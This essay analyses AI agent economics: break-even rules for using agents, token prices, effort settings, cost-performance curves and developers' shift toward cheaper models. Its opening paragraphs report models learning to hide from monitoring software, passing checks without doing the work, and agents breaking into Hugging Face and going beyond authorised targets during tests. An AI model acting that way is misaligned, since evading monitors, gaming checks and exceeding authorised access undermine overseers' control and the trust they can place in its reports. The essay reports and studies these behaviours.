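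Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently teach models to hide from the software that monitors them, because evading it is the most efficient way to earn the reward. Gray Swan attributes much of this cheating to training that rewards a model for passing a check, whether or not it did the work. Researchers widely accept this mechanism, but neither source measured how much a given amount of such training worsens a model's judgement.

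The 2026 papers on research taste don't measure it either. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The agents' first choice matched the auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' ideas with the papers researchers went on to publish. Where the two differed, experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the AI's were less feasible and less likely to succeed.

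Both papers find that judgement is weak relative to the ability to produce ideas. That fits the mechanism, but it would also fit slow improvement in judgement from a low level. Neither paper compares successive versions of a model trained in different ways. To show a trade-off, researchers would have to take one base model, give copies of it different amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and test all of them on vague requests. Only the companies can easily do that with a frontier model.

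Restraint has improved sharply in some tests, which is evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given an impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on the alignment part of GDPx, a test of professional work. That was four times the previous best, largely because the model asked permission before acting and kept personal data private in healthcare and insurance tasks.

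These gains were in behaviour that someone knew how to score. A model that asks permission before sending a patient's records may still rewrite half a project when asked to fix one bug, if no test in its training penalised that.

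## How prices and spending can look like capability

Changes in price can also make a model seem to improve suddenly or stop improving. When a company cuts the price of a good model, people try it on work they had never given it, and some of them will conclude that the model has improved. A company can also raise a model's score by letting it use more tokens, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much that cost.

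### When trying an agent pays

The calculation of when an agent saves time also works in money, with the price of tokens included. Suppose a job costs h to do by hand. An agent's attempt costs c in tokens, checking the result costs r, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, a person does the job by hand anyway. Trying the agent first is cheaper when:

c + r + (1 − p)h < h

which rearranges to:

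p > (c + r) / h

Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour, at $60, and checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, at $15. If each attempt costs $15 in tokens, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save money. At $5, it has to succeed more than a third of the time. If it succeeds 40 percent of the time, cutting the price from $15 to $5 would take the programmer from never using it to using it for all of these jobs, with no change in the model.

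The same limit applies to someone who keeps retrying until the agent succeeds. If attempts are independent, success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost per completed task is (c + r)/p. That is less than h exactly when p is above (c + r)/h.

Because its work has to be checked, the agent in this example must succeed more than 25 percent of the time even if its tokens are free. The rule assumes that checking catches every failure. If some failures get through and take more than an hour to fix, the required success rate is higher.

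### What the Opus price cut could explain

Opus 4, released in May 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, The Decoder reported. Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. Without the discount for recently processed text, an attempt that read 670,000 tokens and wrote 67,000 would have cost about $15 at Opus 4's prices and $5 at Opus 4.5's.

For subscribers, usage limits mattered more than price, because another attempt costs them nothing until they reach the limit. Anthropic gave subscribers on its more expensive plans an Opus allowance about the size of their old Sonnet allowance. Opus 4.5 wrote about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.5 on a standard coding test, so an allowance that counted only output would have lasted almost twice as long with Opus. The gain would have been smaller if the limits also counted input.

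The price cut arrived with a better model, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the new model raises the success rate from 37 to 61 percent, as halving the errors per step does for 100-step jobs. With the same $60 job and $15 check, the average cost per job is:

| Agent's success rate | At $15 an attempt | At $5 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | $67.80 | $57.80 |
| 61% | $53.40 | $43.40 |

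Either change alone would make the agent cheaper than the $60 programmer, so someone who got both on the same day couldn't tell which one was responsible. Of the $24.40 total improvement, $10 comes from the lower price and $14.40 from the better model.

Most jobs probably used far fewer tokens than that. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's agents could do a one-hour coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. Before the cut, when prices were three times as high, the same task would have cost $0.90. With 15 minutes of checking, the required success rate would have fallen only from 28 percent to 26 percent. The cut therefore mattered for long jobs and for people who kept reaching their limits, but hardly at all for people who paid by the token for one-hour jobs.

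The price cut also can't have just given more programmers access to an ability that the older Opus already had. On CORE-Bench in Claude Code, Opus 4.1 did worse than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 did far better than either, so even programmers already paying for Opus 4.1 would have found the new model much better on that test. Programmers who noticed a change in Codex that winter weren't using Opus, so its price cut can't explain what they noticed.

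Price better explains how many people noticed. A customer that Anthropic quoted at launch called earlier Opus models "cost prohibitive", and the note-taking software company Notion offered Opus in its agent for the first time. If Anthropic had released the same model at $15 and $75, fewer people would have tried it, but those who did would probably have been as impressed. No published study separates the effect of price from that of capability.

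### Higher scores at a higher price

Five months after cutting the price of its best model, Anthropic introduced a much more expensive one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Claude Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6. The price then fell with each generation:

| Model | Release | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
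| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

Todd suggests, based on this fivefold price, that an unusual increase in size caused the jump in Mythos Preview's score, but the price is weak evidence of size. Anthropic sold the preview to a small group and promised participants up to $100 million in credits, so it had little reason to set a competitive price. Seven months later, it was selling a stronger model for about a third of the price.

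Fable 5 cost much more to run than Opus 4.8 for a modest gain on general tests. The Decoder reported that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher.

People can get a higher score from the same model by paying for a higher effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the index at its lowest effort, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at its highest, using 143.7 million. That is about 2.3 points for each doubling of output. Going from 65 to 66 raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

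When a company compares a new model at maximum effort with an old one, a few points of the gain can therefore come from extra spending. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 when both ran at maximum effort. If the rate of 2.3 points per doubling also held between versions, the extra tokens alone would add nearly 2 points.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model's score at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted. Zvi noted that Fable 5.2's lead on the Intelligence Index disappears one effort setting lower, so the lead partly reflects how much people can choose to spend on the model.

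Other results suggest that Fable 5.2 is a real improvement over Fable 5.1. At the same xhigh effort, its score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4 to 49.1 percent, while the price per token fell by a fifth. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, Fable 5.2 at high effort met the professional standard on 41.3 percent of projects, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. The same effort label can mean more tokens in a newer model, and Anthropic doesn't give token counts with these scores. But at 2.3 points per doubling, no plausible increase in tokens would explain gains of 17 and 23 points, unless extra effort raises scores far more on these tests than on the index.

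#### What METR's horizons cost

METR's time horizons also depend on spending, because METR lets each agent keep using tokens until its performance levels off. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. It divides the cost of an attempt by the hours the task takes a person, and assumes that human work costs $120 an hour. At the task length where each agent was cheapest, the cost per hour ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

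Agents cost far more on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a 45-minute task would cost about $10, compared with $90 for a person. If checking the work takes a quarter as long as doing the task, GPT-5 has to succeed 36 percent of the time to break even, and it succeeds about half the time. An attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, the same as a person, so it wouldn't save money even if GPT-5 always succeeded.

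Ord suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. If GPT-5 really cost a quarter as much, using it on two-hour tasks would just break even. Even then, an agent would save no money on tasks as long as METR's headline time horizon until its price fell. Ord saw moderate evidence that the cost per hour was rising with the horizon, but he was reading a handful of models from a chart that METR had drawn for another purpose.

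### Comparing models along a cost curve

A fairer way to compare models is to run each one at several effort settings and plot its score against the cost per task. If the new model's curve is higher at every cost, it is better at any budget. If the two curves cross, which model is better depends on the budget. If the new model's curve only extends the old one to higher costs, people can spend more than before, but anyone who keeps to their old budget gains nothing. Researchers say a model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores at least as well for less money.

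Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used this idea to estimate how much of the recent progress people had paid for. They combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and calculated what each model cost to run on three tests. They then fitted the trend in scores twice, once against time alone and once with cost included:

log-odds of the score = a + b × time

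log-odds of the score = a + b′ × time + d × log(cost)

If the yearly rate of progress with cost held fixed (b′) is much smaller than the overall rate (b), much of the apparent progress went along with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the rate was 1.30 a year overall but 0.68 with cost held fixed, so about half of the progress came with higher costs. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was smaller, 1.10 against 0.89. One suggested explanation is that coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

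That result is evidence against the idea that coding gains before Opus 4.5 came mainly from companies spending more on each answer. But it rests on 13 data points for coding, and the uncertainty in each rate is larger than the difference between the rates.

Some coding models also rank differently when cost is taken into account. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition found Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of the cost-performance frontier and cheaper models, including Haiku and Sol, at the other end. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score of the eight models that Cognition compared across versions, but Cognition didn't name it among the models on that frontier.

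Companies can compare models on whichever measures suit them. Zvi noted that most of OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 showed the Claude models reaching similar top scores to OpenAI's at a much higher cost. Anthropic's table leaves cost out. Both presentations can be accurate, but they would give readers different ideas of who was ahead.

The harness, the software around a model, also affects its score and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, for $4,100 when ARC Prize used software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, it scored 70.3 percent and cost $24,200. Sol, the cheaper model, scored 98.2 percent with the adapted software for $1,500.

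Scores that are expensive to reach at first often become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues note that in late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Two years later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 98.5 percent of them for 17 cents per task. The leap in o3's score depended on heavy spending, but it was also an early sign of performance that would later become affordable.

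Even a cost curve leaves out the cost of having a person check the work. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and an expensive one costs $4 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Counting only tokens, the cheap model costs $1.67 per completed task and the expensive one $5.33. If checking adds $15 per attempt, the expensive model becomes the cheaper choice, at $25.33 per completed task against $26.67. Published figures for cost per task usually cover only the tokens for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so they make cheap models look better than they would to an employer who pays for checking.

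### Token prices and the cost of finished work

Tokens have become much cheaper for a given level of ability. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole test and estimated that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For coding, they estimated a factor of 4.7 each year, but the 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the estimate is consistent with no fall.

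Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much. People who always want the best model therefore see their bills rise, even though last year's ability gets cheaper.

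The average price of a token can fall because developers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The September 2026 edition of its data showed the average token price falling by 23.2 percent, the third monthly fall in a row, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 56 percent of the tokens but accounted for only 14 percent of the spending, so the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. In April, open-weight models had handled 13 percent of the tokens. If the price ratio had been the same throughout, the switch to open-weight models alone would have cut the average price by about 42 percent between April and September.

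#### How many tokens a job takes

The cost of a coding job depends on how many tokens the agent uses as well as the price per token, and token use is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that input tokens make up most of the cost of agentic coding, even with the discount for cached text, because the agent keeps rereading its history. It also finds that agents' advance estimates of their own token use have only a weak to moderate correlation with actual use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) concludes that specifying a task carefully can cut spending substantially on some tasks.

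A model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports a test in which models matched audio recordings to printed text. Opus 5 cost $12.50 per million output tokens at batch rates and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $15, but Opus 5 wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. As a result, each unit of work cost 21 percent more with Opus 5 at its cheapest setting and 80 percent more at high effort. The testers had written the prompt for GPT-5.6, which may have put Opus 5 at a disadvantage.

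Anthropic raised the cost of using Opus without changing its list price per token when it released Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville studied more than a million requests from people who had moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. OpenRouter also counts text in its own fixed units, so Summerville could separate the effect of the new tokenizer from changes in what people asked.

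Opus 4.7's new tokenizer produced 32 to 45 percent more tokens for equivalent text. Bills for prompts longer than 2,000 tokens rose by only 12 to 27 percent, because long sessions consist mostly of cached text, which companies charge little for. Very short prompts became slightly cheaper because Opus 4.7 gave shorter answers to them. List prices did not change, so a developer who compared only those would have missed the increase in what Opus cost for the same work.

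A model's cost on a test can also fall much further than its token price, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on OpenAI's test of professional work.

Changes in billing have similar effects. During 2026, AI companies moved many customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing, and Khaleej Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026) reports that the cost of completing a task was rising even as token prices fell. Uber reportedly used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped its employees' use. For an employee on a flat subscription, c is zero until the limit, so the agent in the first example has to succeed only 25 percent of the time to be worth using, compared with 33 percent at $5 an attempt. Some jobs worth giving to an agent in January would therefore no longer have been worth it in June, even with the same model.

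### Who still pays for the best models

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Some of that rise probably reflects better agents, since OpenAI's estimate of how often they complete its researchers' tasks also rose over those months. But the dollar figures overstate the cost to OpenAI, which doesn't pay its own list prices and so can accept a lower success rate. The figures also depend on which model people choose. GPT-6 Astra launched in September at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Central, so a researcher who switched and used the same number of tokens would appear to have used 2.5 times as much.

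Customers who pay the list price were moving the other way. In August, the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reported that customers were adopting Fable 5 more slowly than earlier top models. By October, The Information's headline *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* described a wider trend.

Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* reports that Ramp, a corporate card company, found that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53 to 45 percent during August. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art, and that the six models handling most of those tokens had about 77 percent of the best model's performance at 2.5 percent of Fable 5's cost.

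The best models kept improving and developers kept adopting new ones, which is evidence that capability had not stalled. Tunguz calculates that the best score on the Intelligence Index had risen by about two-thirds since the previous November, gaining three to five points roughly every quarter. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), Vercel's figures show teams adopting new models within days of release, and Opus 5.5 took the largest share of spending in October, its first full month. Many of the newer models developers switched to were cheaper than the very best.

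The break-even rule predicts this. An expensive model is worth its extra cost over a cheap one when:

extra cost per attempt < (gain in success rate) × h

For the same $60 job, if the cheap model succeeds 60 percent of the time and the expensive one 75 percent, the expensive one is worth up to $9 more per attempt. If a year later they succeed 93 and 97 percent of the time, both have improved a great deal, but the expensive model is worth only $2.40 more. The better cheap models get at ordinary work, the less extra it is worth paying for the best one, even if it is improving quickly.

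Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies facing rising bills realised they didn't always need the most advanced model. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the weaker growth of OpenAI and Anthropic to competition from other American models. In December 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models cost 90 percent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet open-weight models handled only about a tenth of Vercel's tokens that month. A low price wasn't enough then, but Big Technology thinks the cheaper models have since become good at using tools through a harness, the skill agents need most.

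Price and adequacy don't fully explain spending on Fable 5. The export controls interrupted its launch, and some users disliked its safeguards. Ramp's August figures also come from just before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the share of spending on frontier models has risen and fallen before.

For jobs that take a person much longer than an hour, the same rule favours the expensive models. On a two-week job that would cost $4,800 by hand, a 15-point gain in the success rate is worth $720 per attempt. Zvi reached the same conclusion from using the models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he expects Fable 5.2 not to be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic tells customers to start with Opus 5.5 at medium effort.
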